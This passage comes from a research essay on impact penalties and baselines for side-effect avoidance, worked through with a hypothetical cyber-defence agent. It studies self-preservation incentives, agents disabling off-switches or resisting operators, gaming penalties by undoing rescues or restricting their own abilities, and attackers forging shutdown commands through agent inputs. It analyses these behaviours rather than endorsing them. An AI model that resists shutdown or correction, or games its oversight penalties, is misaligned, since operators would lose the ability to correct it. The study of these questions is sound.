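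*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. People would want the agent to close the door, which partly undoes its own action. For this reason, the paper recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode, though it acknowledges that an agent with this baseline may put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

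Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of case by their relation to the task. The open door is only a means of getting to the shop, whereas the intact vase is the purpose of the task. The suspended accounts are like the door, and the archive is like the vase. The penalty formula does not make this distinction. With the absolute difference, it gives the defender a reason both to reopen the accounts and to delete the archive, because the baseline world has working accounts and no archive.

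### A reward for every step the archive survives

One fix is to change the task reward and keep the baseline. Vika proposed replacing the single reward for rescuing the vase with a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is intact and 0 otherwise. The paper on future tasks proposes the same change. The argument is that designers cannot list everything an agent should not do, but can reasonably say which results belong to the task.

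Let r be the reward for each step on which the archive is intact. The defender gains r − β · d(P ; D) per step by keeping the archive, and nothing per step once the archive is gone. It keeps the archive if

r > β · d(P ; D)

For a defender that can delete the archive, this gives the following thresholds:

| Version of RR | Reward needed per step | With β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted, absolute | more than β/3 | more than 0.2 |
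| Discounted, truncated | more than about β/300 | more than 0.002 |
| Undiscounted, truncated | any positive amount | any positive amount |

Under the undiscounted absolute difference with r = 1 and β = 0.6, keeping the archive for ten steps is worth 8, while blocking the attack and then deleting the archive is worth 0.8, so the repair works here. A reward of 1 is enough for any β below 3. At β = 300, the highest weight that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the reward would have to exceed 100.

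An operator who doesn't know how large an attack will be could set r above β. RR is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1, and the reward would always outweigh the penalty. But the reward would also outweigh the penalty for any damage the defender did to keep the archive. The defender would still choose the less harmful of two ways to save the archive, but it would wipe every other server if that were the only way. Lindner and colleagues object more generally that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of the rewarded states.

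They have two further objections. The first is that some tasks have no clear finished state. "The archive is intact" is easy to check, but "the network is secure" is not, and a defender's job may be closer to the latter. The second is that a reward that continues after the task gives the agent a new reason to avoid being shut down.

The threshold is the same for the records officer's lawful deletion as for the attack. Any reward large enough to make the defender keep the archive from the attacker will also make it keep the archive from the officer, unless the reward stops when the deletion is lawful. Without that exception, the task reward restores the incentive to obstruct the officer that the inaction baseline had removed.

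Lindner and colleagues suggest changing the baseline instead, using a causal graph (a diagram of what causes what). The agent would be free to offset its effects, except those that follow from reaching the goal. If the goal is "attack blocked", the archive's survival follows from it, so the defender may not undo that. The defender can still restore the suspended accounts, because their suspension does not follow from the goal. Someone must supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

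Vika's simpler alternative is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the defender blocks the attack and collects its reward, the baseline becomes P, because doing nothing from P leaves the archive intact. Keeping the archive then has no penalty, and deleting it has an undiscounted penalty of 1/3.

The method assumes that rewards are rare and come only when the task is actually complete. If the operators also reward the defender for detecting the intruder, that reward arrives while the attack is still pending. The baseline then restarts in T, and one step of inaction returns it to D.

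## Stepwise baselines accept each loss as the new default

The stepwise inaction baseline also restarts, but at every step, whether or not the agent has earned a reward. The agent compares only its last action with the no-op, then starts again from the current state of the world.

In the archive example, blocking the attack in T takes the defender to P, while the no-op would have led to D. Under undiscounted RR with the absolute difference, the stepwise penalty is 1/3, the same as with the inaction baseline. One step later, the inaction baseline is still D, but the stepwise baseline is P, because doing nothing in P leaves the archive intact. With the stepwise baseline, keeping the archive therefore adds nothing to the penalty, and deleting it adds another 1/3.

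With a single reward of 1, a weight of 0.6 and ten steps to go, as before, the plans compare like this:

| Plan | Result with the inaction baseline | Result with the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stand by | 0 | 0 |
| Block and keep the archive | −1 | 0.8 |
| Block, then delete the archive | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With a stepwise baseline, the defender does best by keeping what it saved. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the agent receives the penalty for each transition only once, together with the reward for that transition, so undoing its work afterwards does not reduce the penalty.

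A second attack remains a problem, as it was under the inaction baseline, because the agent incurs no penalty for letting it through and another 1/3 for blocking it. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent no longer has an incentive to delete the archive, but it still has an incentive to let somebody else do so.

### Standing by never incurs a penalty

Turner and colleagues designed the baseline so that doing nothing has no penalty, and this holds however much an attacker destroys. The defender therefore has no reason to obstruct the records officer, and it has a reason to obstruct the attacker only if the task reward provides one.

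An experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* shows what this can lead to, although it has a trapped person instead of an attacker. An agent in a small gridworld earns 1 for reaching a goal square and loses 0.01 per step. A person is stuck in a vat, and the agent can free them only by smashing it. The task reward doesn't mention the person. The penalty uses the stepwise baseline and counts only losses. In some runs the agent also had an empathy term, which applies its own value estimates to the other person's position. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent freed the person:

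| Position of the vat | Task reward only | With the penalty | With the penalty and the empathy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shortest path to the goal | 0.987 | 0.003 | 0.998 |
| Beside the path | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 |

The rescues in the first column were accidental, since the agent smashed the vat to take a shortcut. The penalty stopped it from doing so, and the person stayed inside. A penalty on losses includes the broken vat but not the benefit to the person. Defenders are often in a similar position, because they may have to wipe a disk or cut a connection to save something else, and they would be penalized for that damage but not for standing by.

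### Inaction rollouts

Comparing states after only one step misses delayed consequences. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. When it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the agent is never penalized. An inaction rollout fixes this by comparing what happens over later steps if the agent does nothing after its action with what happens if it does nothing from the start of that step. The vase breaks only in the branch where the agent dropped it.

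Turner and colleagues compare the two branches at a single later moment. Their results did not depend on how late that moment was, as long as the relevant events had time to happen. Krakovna and colleagues compare the branches at every later step and give earlier steps more weight:

rollout value of s = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after k no-ops from s, and V is the quantity the deviation measure tracks, such as the reachability of one state. The weights add up to 1.

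Rollouts treat a rescue the same way. Suppose the attack on the archive is due in two steps, and let V be 1 while the archive is intact and 0 afterwards. If the defender blocks the attack now, the archive is intact in both branches of a one-step comparison, so the penalty is zero. With rollouts, the branch with the block has a value of 1 and the other has a value of 1 − γ², because the archive survives there for only two steps. The absolute difference is γ², or 0.98 when γ is 0.99, so blocking early incurs nearly the full penalty. Stopping an attack that is n steps away incurs γⁿ, which is still 0.37 at a hundred steps. Under the method of Turner and colleagues, the penalty is full if the attack would land before the comparison and zero if it would land later. The truncated difference removes the penalty for the rescue in each case and keeps the penalty for the dropped vase.

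Both methods assume that the agent goes idle after a single action. Lindner and colleagues object that if the agent jumps, the rollout leaves out the landing. Likewise, if a defender disconnects a server for one step to clean it, the server stays disconnected in the rollout, so the defender is penalized as if the loss were permanent. Reconnecting the server then incurs a second penalty under the absolute difference, because doing nothing would have left it disconnected. Lindner and colleagues suggest rolling out the agent's current policy instead.

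The same assumption can make a penalty too small. Suppose an attacker tries to break into one server at every step, and the defender blocks each attempt. If the defender blocked once and then went idle, the server would fall one step later. The two branches therefore differ only at the first step, which has a weight of 1 − γ, or 0.01. Closing the security hole permanently makes a lasting difference, so it incurs the full penalty of 1. With the absolute difference, blocking by hand incurs a smaller total penalty than repairing the hole for the first hundred steps. Without rollouts, each block would incur the full penalty, as with the inaction baseline, so the stepwise baseline would lose its advantage of counting a rescue only once when the attacker is persistent.

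### A siege of ten servers

A longer attack shows how the penalties under the three baselines add up over time. An attacker tries to destroy ten servers, a different one at each step, and leaves after the tenth attempt. The operators switch the defender on at the start, but it is cut off for steps 1 to 3, and the attacker destroys three servers. From step 4, the defender blocks every attempt.

The deviation is the share of servers whose condition differs from the baseline, whether better or worse. This measure is simpler than RR or AUP because it depends on which servers are running, not on what the defender could still do. The figures leave out the penalty weight.

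With the stepwise baseline, the defender incurs no penalty in the first three steps because it does nothing. Each of the seven blocks that follow makes a difference of one server, which adds 0.1, for a total of 0.7. Rollouts would not change this total, since the attacker doesn't return to a server.

With the inaction baseline, one more server falls at each step in the imagined world, while the defender keeps seven running in the actual one. The penalty is 0.1 at step 4 and rises by 0.1 per step to 0.7 at step 10, for a total of 2.8. The starting-state baseline has all ten servers running, so the penalty is 0.1 at step 1, 0.2 at step 2 and 0.3 at each of the remaining eight steps, for a total of 2.7.

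| Baseline | Total by step 10 if the defender never blocks | Total by step 10 if it blocks from step 4 | Penalty at each later step if it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Inaction | 0 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Starting state | 5.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The totals of 2.8 and 2.7 are close, but the first is for the seven servers the defender saved and the second is for the three it lost. Only the starting-state baseline penalises blocking less than standing by. The stepwise baseline still discourages defence, though much less than the inaction baseline does. The gap between them keeps growing, and by step 20 the totals are 0.7 for stepwise and 9.8 for inaction.

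### Restoring the three lost servers

Suppose the defender can rebuild the lost servers from backups once the attacker has left. Under the stepwise baseline, the loss became part of the default as soon as it happened, because doing nothing leaves the servers down. Rebuilding them therefore counts as a change and incurs a one-time penalty of 0.3, the same penalty that preventing the loss would have incurred.

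Under the inaction baseline, all ten servers are down in the imagined world, so rebuilding three more raises the penalty from 0.7 to 1 at every later step. Under the starting-state baseline, the same repair returns the world to where it began and lowers the penalty by 0.3 at every later step.

A task reward can outweigh the penalty, and a much smaller reward is enough under the stepwise baseline. With a weight of 0.6, rebuilding the three servers brings a single penalty of 0.18. If ten steps remain and the defender earns a reward for each running server at each step, the repair is worthwhile when that reward is above 0.006. Under the inaction baseline, the reward must be above 0.06, however much time is left. But if the reward is only for blocking attacks, the stepwise defender has a small reason to leave the servers down.

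Rewarding the defender for each repair would create a different problem. The defender receives no penalty when an attacker takes a server, so if it earned 1 for every server it rebuilt, it could let the attacker take the same server repeatedly, gaining 1 and losing 0.06 with each repair.

With truncated differences, the stepwise and inaction penalties are zero throughout the siege, because no server is ever worse off than in either baseline. Truncation therefore removes the penalty for defence and repair under these baselines, but any reason to do either has to come from the task reward. The starting-state penalties do not change, because every difference from the starting state is a loss.

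As with the starting-state baseline, RR barely penalizes repairing an archive that always has a backup. The stepwise penalty is zero without discounting. If the repair takes one step and γ is 0.99, the penalty is 0.0033 with the truncated difference and 0.0067 with the absolute one.

Another way to treat repairs is to penalize only changes in the distance from the baseline. Naiff and Goel summarize a 2022 proposal of this kind by Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, in which the agent receives a penalty when the distance grows and a reward when it shrinks. These cancel, so the total penalty depends only on how far the final state is from its baseline. Without discounting, a siege measured from the starting state would end with a total of 0.3, or 1 if the defender never blocked. Rebuilding the three servers would bring the total back to zero. Under the inaction baseline, the total would be 0.7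 before the repair and 1 after it. The reward for reducing the distance therefore helps only if the baseline is a state the operators want to restore.

### The door and the red light

Repair is also an issue when the defender itself started the damage. In 2020 Vika wrote that researchers considered the stepwise baseline the best choice because it avoids both interference and offsetting, and then described a basic problem with it.

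One example is the open front door from the previous section. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* follows the penalty through each step. When the agent opens the door to go to the shop, the rollout predicts that the wind will knock over the vase, so the agent incurs the penalty at once. It incurs this penalty whether or not it goes on to close the door. Once it is outside, a broken vase is what doing nothing leads to, and leaving the door open has no further penalty. If v is the penalty for losing the vase, the options are:

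| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, truncated | v | v |
| Stepwise with rollouts, absolute | v | about 2v |
| Inaction | v at every step once the vase is broken | 0 |

Closing the door also takes an extra step, so the stepwise agent leaves it open.

In Vika's other example, an agent has to drive along a straight road. After the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving at a constant speed by default. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, because the rollout predicts the collision. After that, running the light is the default and has no penalty, while stopping probably has one. The inaction baseline compares the world with one in which the car never left, so it gives the agent a reason to stop.

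These examples are worked out on paper, without trained agents, but they carry over quite directly to a defender. Vika mentions that strangers could come in through the open door. Suppose a defender opens a firewall port to download a security update while an attacker is scanning for open ports. The rollout predicts the break-in, so the defender incurs the penalty when it opens the port. After that, it has no reason to close the port, and if the penalty uses the absolute difference, it has a reason to leave the port open.

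There is a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because it ignores everything before the last action. But an agent that should close the door behind it needs a penalty that depends on its having opened the door, which this baseline ignores. Vika therefore preferred the inaction baseline, combined with the per-step reward described earlier.

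A commenter on Vika's post, adamShimi, suggested comparing both possible outcomes with the current state, so that hitting the pedestrian would count as a bigger change than braking. Alex Turner replied that he liked the idea but it gives agents a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. In the siege, a penalty on the change from one step to the next would be 0.1 for each server that falls and zero for each block. The defender's total penalty would be 0.3 by step 10, or 1 if it never blocked. The penalty would favour defence without repeating forever. But it would also count the records officer's deletion as a loss, so the incentive to interfere would return.

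Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for that long. A defender could then suspend staff accounts and restore them within the same period without a penalty for the suspension. Anything it left unfinished at the end would become part of the next default. The period would have to be longer than a typical attack, but a longer period also gives the defender more time to collect a reward and delete what it saved.

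### Resetting the baseline after a reward

Vika also proposed a hybrid baseline that restarts after each task reward. It protects a rescued vase and still gives the agent a reason to close the door, because opening the door earns no reward and so the baseline still runs from the start. Vika clarified in the comments that the agent must keep applying no-ops from the rewarded state. Keeping that state fixed would turn the hybrid into a starting-state baseline.

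In the siege, the penalty depends on when the defender is rewarded. If it earns a reward for every block, and each step's penalty is computed before the reset, it incurs a penalty of 0.1 per block and 0.7 in total, as with the stepwise baseline. If it earns a single reward when the attacker leaves, it incurs 2.8 by step 10 and nothing afterwards. In both cases the last reset makes the three lost servers part of the default. If the defender then rebuilds them, it incurs 0.3 at every step until another reward arrives, whereas under the stepwise baseline it would incur 0.3 only once.

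The reset also affects temporary measures. Suppose the defender has suspended all staff accounts and earns its reward when the attack ends. The baseline then starts from a world with suspended accounts, so restoring them counts as a change. Vika noted that the hybrid still needs inaction rollouts at each reset, and these would penalize the defender for accounts that will stay suspended. But the penalty comes at the same moment as the reward, so the defender could avoid it only by restoring the accounts just before the attack ends.

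Unlike the stepwise baseline, the ordinary inaction baseline also requires the agent to track how many steps have passed. Vika suggested drawing one state at random from the inaction rollout and using it as the baseline throughout. In the siege, the draw might give the state after step 5, with five servers down. A defender that kept seven running would then incur a penalty of 0.2 per step under the absolute difference, which it could avoid by letting two more fall. Under the truncated difference, it would incur no penalty until a sixth server fell. The number of servers the penalty protects would therefore depend on the draw.

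### Changing what doing nothing leads to

Since the penalty depends on what would have happened otherwise, an agent may be able to lower it by changing that alternative. Suppose the defender in the siege can switch on a rule at step 4 that blocks every later attempt automatically. Without rollouts, switching it on saves one server compared with doing nothing, which incurs a penalty of 0.1. After that, doing nothing also keeps the servers safe, so the later penalties are zero. The total penalty is 0.1 instead of 0.7. With the rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues and a γ of 0.99, switching on the rule incurs about 0.68, so the reduction almost disappears.

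Stuart Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* describes a version of this problem that rollouts do not obviously prevent. Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to limit its own choices later. Such an agent is exploitable because it can lose reward to its environment and get nothing in return.

Armstrong's example is a robot on a grid that earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty is AUP with one auxiliary goal, worth p, for reaching a red button. Walking to the blue button takes the robot closer to the red one and then away from it, and each change in distance incurs a penalty. The robot can instead start by blocking itself from moving south for more than 30 turns, which only rules out moves it did not intend to make. This incurs one penalty because it makes the red button much harder to reach. After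 that, the robot's position hardly affects its ability to reach the red button, so it can walk straight to the blue one without further penalties.

Whether this lowers the robot's penalty depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and a block of 31 turns, Armstrong's formulas give a penalty of about 0.45p for the block and 0.50p for the direct walk. With γ at 0.99, the penalty is about 0.22p for the block and 0.08p for the walk, so the robot would walk directly.

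One reply to Armstrong was that the inconsistency comes from treating the restriction as something outside the environment. If the state records which moves the robot has blocked, the AUP reward depends only on the state and the action, and an agent with such a reward is normally consistent over time. But the reward then depends on whether the robot has restricted itself, which designers presumably do not want. Another reply was that the other baselines can produce the same behaviour. Armstrong agrees that his argument extends to them, so changing the baseline would not solve the problem.

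An attacker could try to exploit this by offering the defender a convenient way to give up abilities. Suppose much of the defender's AUP penalty comes from routine work that changes how easily it can use the backup system. The attacker forges an access review that offers to revoke the defender's backup rights for a month. Accepting incurs one penalty but reduces the penalties for routine work afterwards. If the defender earns its reward only for blocking attacks, it may lose nothing by accepting, and it then cannot restore what the attacker destroys. This is an inference from Armstrong's example, which has no attacker. The trick would fail if the one-off penalty were larger than the later reduction in penalties, if the task reward covered restored servers, or if the defender could not change its own permissions.

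## Penalties on gaining ability, and whether the defender may protect itself

So far, truncated differences have suited a defender better than absolute ones, because they leave most rescues unpenalized. Turner and colleagues penalize gains anyway, so that designers can still shut an agent down. If an agent has the wrong goal, it must remain able to pursue the right one, and its designers must remain able to correct it. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will shut it down if it does nothing. It gets no reward once it is off, so it has a reason to hide in the factory. A penalty on losses alone does not discourage hiding, but the absolute difference does, because it counts the ability the agent keeps by hiding as a gain.

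An attacker may also want to shut the defender down, since an unguarded archive is easier to erase. If staying on counts as a gain in ability when the operators try to shut the defender down, it also counts as one when the attacker tries.

### The off-switch experiments

In the environment that Turner and colleagues designed, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch by touching it. Two steps are too few to reach the goal, so the best outcome is that the agent leaves the switch alone and fails the task. Krakovna and colleagues ran the same test with two of the three baselines. They left out the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, and this one isn't deterministic.

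| Baseline | Differences counted | Krakovna and colleagues (RR and attainable utility) | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Absolute | Left the switch alone | AUP disabled it |
| Starting state | Truncated | Left the switch alone | Not tested |
| Inaction | Absolute | Left the switch alone | AUP left it alone |
| Inaction | Truncated | Disabled it | RR disabled it |
| Stepwise inaction | Absolute | Not tested | AUP left it alone, but model-free AUP disabled it |
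| Stepwise inaction | Truncated | Not tested | AUP disabled it |

An agent with no penalty also disabled the switch. The forum summary *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* notes that the two studies disagree only about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues explain that their agent could still have disabled the switch in the starting state, so disabling it made little difference to the agent's abilities.

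The weights may explain part of the disagreement, since only Krakovna and colleagues tuned theirs for each environment. Turner and colleagues report that their starting-state agent did leave the switch alone when the weight was above 1.

### A penalty of 1 or 250

Model-free AUP failed because it looks only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. With a discount of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. They value waiting for one step at 0.996/(1 − 0.996), or 249, because auxiliary values are calculated as if the agent will act optimally afterwards, and it can still disable the switch at the next step. Disabling the switch now therefore incurs a penalty of only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown, where the agent receives no reward, would give a penalty of 250.

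Taken literally, the example is slightly worse than that, because an agent that waits and then disables the switch in time is never off. Waiting should therefore also be worth 250, and the penalty should be zero.

Dividing by 249 and multiplying by the default weight of 0.67 gives a one-step penalty of about 0.003 and a penalty relative to shutdown of about 0.67. Reaching the goal earns 1, but it also ends the episode, and with it the agent's ability to pursue anything else, which brings a further penalty of 0.67. With the penalty relative to shutdown, the agent would lose 0.67 at the switch and then gain only 0.33 at the goal, so it does better by letting the episode end.

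This probably also explains why model-free AUP left the switch alone only when the weight was above 1. At such weights, the penalty for reaching the goal exceeds the reward in every environment, so the agent gains nothing from the extra time.

### Theorem 3, with an attacker at the switch

Alex Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), an early forum post on AUP, proves a more general result about shutdown. It measures penalties against an impact unit, which is the penalty for some small reference action such as making one paperclip. The designer allows the agent a budget of N such units. Task utility lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the best action for the task is one that prevents something from disabling the agent, and that staying on is worth a further U. According to Theorem 3, the agent accepts being disabled whenever

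U < penalty for avoiding it / (N × impact unit)

Since U cannot be more than 1, a scaled penalty above 1 is enough to deter the agent, whatever its task. In Turner's example, there is a 95% chance that a human will switch the agent off, and each of three auxiliary goals is worth 1 if the agent stays on and 0 if it doesn't. Disabling the switch raises the average auxiliary value by 0.95. With N = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9, so the agent does not disable the switch.

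The post says that the theorem covers anything in the environment that may disable the agent, not only designated off-switches. Turner counted this as a strength, because it removes a general drive towards self-protection. But the theorem then also covers an attacker's malware. If an attacker takes the human's place, the penalty for resisting is still 1.9.

Acting early does not help the defender here. If the attacker has only a 1% chance of switching the defender off, the defender incurs a penalty of 0.02 for protecting itself and gains at most 0.01.

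The argument that a defender will let an enemy disable it has these steps:

1. If the defender does nothing, the attacker will switch it off.
2. A defender that is off cannot pursue any auxiliary goal.
3. Protecting itself therefore leaves its auxiliary values higher than doing nothing would.
4. The penalty counts gains as well as losses.
5. The penalty is larger than the reward the defender expects from staying on.
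6. The defender therefore does nothing, and the attacker can move on to the archive.

None of these steps depends on who is shutting the defender down. If the reward at stake and the forecast are the same, a penalty that makes the defender accept shutdown by its operators will also make it accept shutdown by an enemy. This conclusion follows from the formulas, but neither study tested it with an attacker. Whether it holds in a particular case depends mainly on the forecast and the size of the reward.

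### Slow attacks and large rewards

The penalty can only reflect a shutdown that the forecast includes. The planning agents in Turner and colleagues' study looked nine steps ahead. If an attacker needed twenty steps to lock the defender out, the forecast would end before the lockout, and the defender could protect itself with almost no penalty. It could also escape a slow shutdown that its operators had started. A short forecast therefore distinguishes shutdowns by their speed, not by whether an attacker or an operator started them.

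The reward matters because Theorem 3 assumes that total task utility never exceeds 1. A defender that earns a reward for every step on which the archive is intact, as in the remedy for offsetting, can lose much more than that. Suppose the archive will fall as soon as the defender is off, and ten steps remain. For simplicity, let the difference between being on and off count as 1, with a weight of 0.67. The stepwise baseline then penalizes self-protection once, by 0.67, while the inaction baseline penalizes it by 0.67 at every step.

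| Reward per step | Total reward | Stepwise inaction (penalty 0.67) | Inaction (penalty 6.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Lets the attacker switch it off | Lets the attacker switch it off |
| 0.5 | 5 | Protects itself | Lets the attacker switch it off |
| 1 | 10 | Protects itself | Protects itself |

The defender would respond the same way if its operators tried to switch it off, because it stops receiving reward whether they or the attackers disable it. So a reward that makes the defender robust against attackers also makes it harder for the operators to correct.

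The scale in the 2019 paper adds a complication that the 2018 version doesn't have. Suppose its divisor, the auxiliary value that doing nothing would leave, comes from the same forecast as the penalty, and let p be the probability that someone switches the defender off. Doing nothing then leaves only 1 − p of the defender's ability, and the scaled penalty for protecting itself is λp/(1 − p). The expected benefit is pR, where R is the reward it would earn by staying on. The defender protects itself if

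R > λ/(1 − p)

With λ at 0.67, the reward must be above 0.68 when p is 1%, above 1.34 when p is 50%, and above 6.7 when p is 90%. A defender with a reward of 1 would protect itself against a shutdown with less than a 33% chance of happening and accept a more likely one. Operators would not like this either, because the defender would remove an off-switch they rarely used but leave one they were about to press. If the divisor is calculated only one step ahead, as in the example with 249, the reward must be above roughly λ whatever the probability.

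### Threats

*Towards a New Impact Measure* suggests that AUP gives agents an "approval incentive". An agent that is penalized for changing its chance of being shut down will avoid actions that might make people want to shut it down. Turner admits that the agent might still do small bad things if it were practically sure that nobody would find out.

An attacker could exploit the same incentive with a threat. Suppose the attacker will leave the defender running if it stands aside, but has a 50% chance of switching it off if it blocks the attack. Blocking then halves the defender's expected ability, which adds 0.5λ, or about 0.34, to the penalty. Truncation doesn't remove this addition, because it comes from a loss of ability. Any agent that wants future rewards has some reason to give in to such a threat, and the penalty strengthens that reason.

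### Accepting shutdown or allowing rescues

The archive example also works for an attack on the defender itself. T can stand for "about to be switched off", P for "running, with the threat over" and D for "off". If the defender is also able to switch itself off, the reachability table is unchanged. The undiscounted RR penalties, relative to doing nothing, are:

| Differences counted | Destroying the archive | Saving the archive | Protecting itself |
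|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Truncated | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Krakovna described this trade-off in a forum discussion before the experiments. The absolute difference discourages an agent from avoiding shutdown, but it doesn't distinguish causing an event from preventing it. The truncated difference does, but it also lets the agent avoid shutdown without penalty.

This choice is awkward for a defender because its operators want to penalise it for resisting them but not for saving the archive, and the two acts have the same form in the table. It seems better for the operators to use truncated differences and rely on another mechanism for shutdown, provided that one exists.

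### When the baseline has the defender running

The trade-off looks different if the baseline is a world in which the defender is on. In the comments on Vika's post, adamShimi, who had suggested using the current state as the baseline, expected the agent to let people shut it down, because resisting seemed to have a larger impact. Turner replied that in the current state the agent is running and can avoid shutdown, so letting someone shut it down is a large loss of value.

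The numbers from the earlier example show how completely this reverses the incentive:

| Comparison | Penalty for disabling the switch | Penalty for letting the shutdown happen |
|---|---|---|
| With doing nothing, one step ahead | 1 | 0 |
| With doing nothing, followed until shutdown | 250 | 0 |
| With the current state | 0 | 250 |

A current-state baseline would therefore make the defender hard to disable, for its operators as much as for an attacker. Truncation would not change this, because it still penalizes losses of ability.

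The starting-state baseline can do the same. In the relabelled archive example, relative reachability (RR) penalizes the agent 2/3 per step for being off and 1/3 per step for having protected itself. Turner raised a similar concern about RR in 2018, since an agent that is off can't reach any of the states it could reach at the start. Yet in Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, every agent with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone.

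One likely reason is that shutdown ended the episode, so an agent that was turned off stopped incurring penalties, while one that disabled the switch kept incurring them. If the designer's formula kept adding up penalties after shutdown, the agent would again have an incentive to stay on. Krakovna and colleagues note that their results for absolute and truncated differences do not hold in another environment, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. So it may matter whether an attacker ends the defender's process or freezes it.

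### The penalty on gaining power

Shutdown is the extreme case of a wider concern about power, which Turner defines as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner showed that optimal policies tend to seek power, and extended the result to many other ways of making decisions. A penalty for gaining ability gives an agent less reason to seek power.

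*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that these theorems don't show that agents will try to disempower people. Power in Turner's sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and showing that achieving them would harm anyone takes a further argument. This is also a problem for AUP, because a defender that gets better at its job gains power in this sense even if it threatens nobody.

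Suppose there are ten servers and ten auxiliary goals, one for each server, and each goal is worth 1 if the defender has access to its server. The defender has access to four servers, and during an attack it gives itself access to the other six. The penalty is 6. Dividing by the four servers it would otherwise have access to gives 1.5, and multiplying by a weight of 0.67 gives about 1.

Now suppose the defender has access to all ten from the beginning, and an attacker is about to lock it out of six. Doing nothing would leave it with four, so keeping its access also incurs a penalty of about 1. Measured against inaction, keeping an ability that an attacker is taking away is the same as gaining a new one. Truncation would remove both penalties, even when the defender takes access that its operators never meant it to have.

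### Turner's later assessment

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner was more cautious about AUP. Turner distinguished two senses of corrigibility, an agent's openness to correction. One is whether people can physically turn the agent off, and the other is whether the agent manipulates them into not wanting to. Turner thought AUP could help a good deal with the off-switch in some settings but did little about manipulation, except by removing power as a motive for it. Turner would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible. Turner also expected competition to push companies to allow more and more impact.

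Turner once considered a default policy in which the agent asks its engineers to inspect its plan and then does nothing for a month or two. The baseline would then reflect the engineers' judgment, because if they would reject the plan and shut the agent down, its ability in the baseline would be low and acting anyway would incur a large penalty. But an attacker could switch the defender off long before the month was over, so the baseline could contain a disabled defender even if the engineers approved its plan.

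Turner said that the stepwise baseline is meant to include people's reactions to the agent's actions, but it also includes wind blowing through an open door, and it cannot distinguish between the two. It includes an attacker's reactions in the same way.

### Do newer shutdown proposals recognize an attacker?

If another mechanism handled shutdown, a designer could use truncated differences without giving up the off-switch. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It acts as if it could not affect when it shuts down, so it won't sacrifice anything to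 change the timing.

Unlike AUP, this separates defending the archive from defending oneself. Suppose that closing a security hole lowers the defender's score by 0.1 but saves an archive worth 1, and that the archive's value doesn't depend on how long the defender keeps running. The defender will close the hole. If the hole only allows an attacker to switch the defender off, the defender will leave it open. An attacker who understands this will switch off the defender and then erase the archive.

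Thornley defines length by when shutdown happens, regardless of who causes it, and argues that simple conditions like this are easier to train. A condition about resisting shutdown would be more complex, because whether an action counts as resisting depends on human preferences. For example, an agent that manipulates its user to stay on is resisting, but one that stays on because its user is satisfied is not. An exception for attackers would bring back some of the complexity that the proposal avoids.

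*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires only that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests in certain circumstances, because people may want different behaviour in different cases. A designer could therefore apply the requirement only to requests from the operators and let the defender try to prevent others. The defender would then have to recognize genuine requests, which an attacker would try to forge.

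The off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, involves an agent that is uncertain about its true objective. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains, the agent treats a human's decision to switch it off as evidence that continuing would be bad by its own standards. An attacker's decision provides no such evidence, so an agent that knew an attacker was pressing the switch would not have this reason to defer. However, the agent defers only as long as it needs the information that the human's decision provides. If it can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it wants to know and then decide.

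*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) divides the agent's objective into five parts, in strict order of priority: deference, preserving access to the off-switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The low-impact part is a form of AUP, but the agent's obedience no longer depends on it. The priority on preserving access might even lead a defender to resist an attacker who was trying to cut the operators off from the switch. However, if the attacker could issue a command that the defender mistook for the operators' own, the defender would put obeying it ahead of the archive.

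An attacker may be able to forge a command without access to the defender's controls. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) studies kill switches that work through what an agent reads, such as web pages and tool output. Anyone who controls those inputs can use such a switch, which makes it attractive for stopping a malicious agent that somebody else is running. Attackers could also easily stop a defender that obeyed the same kind of signal, since its work includes reading files and messages they have written.

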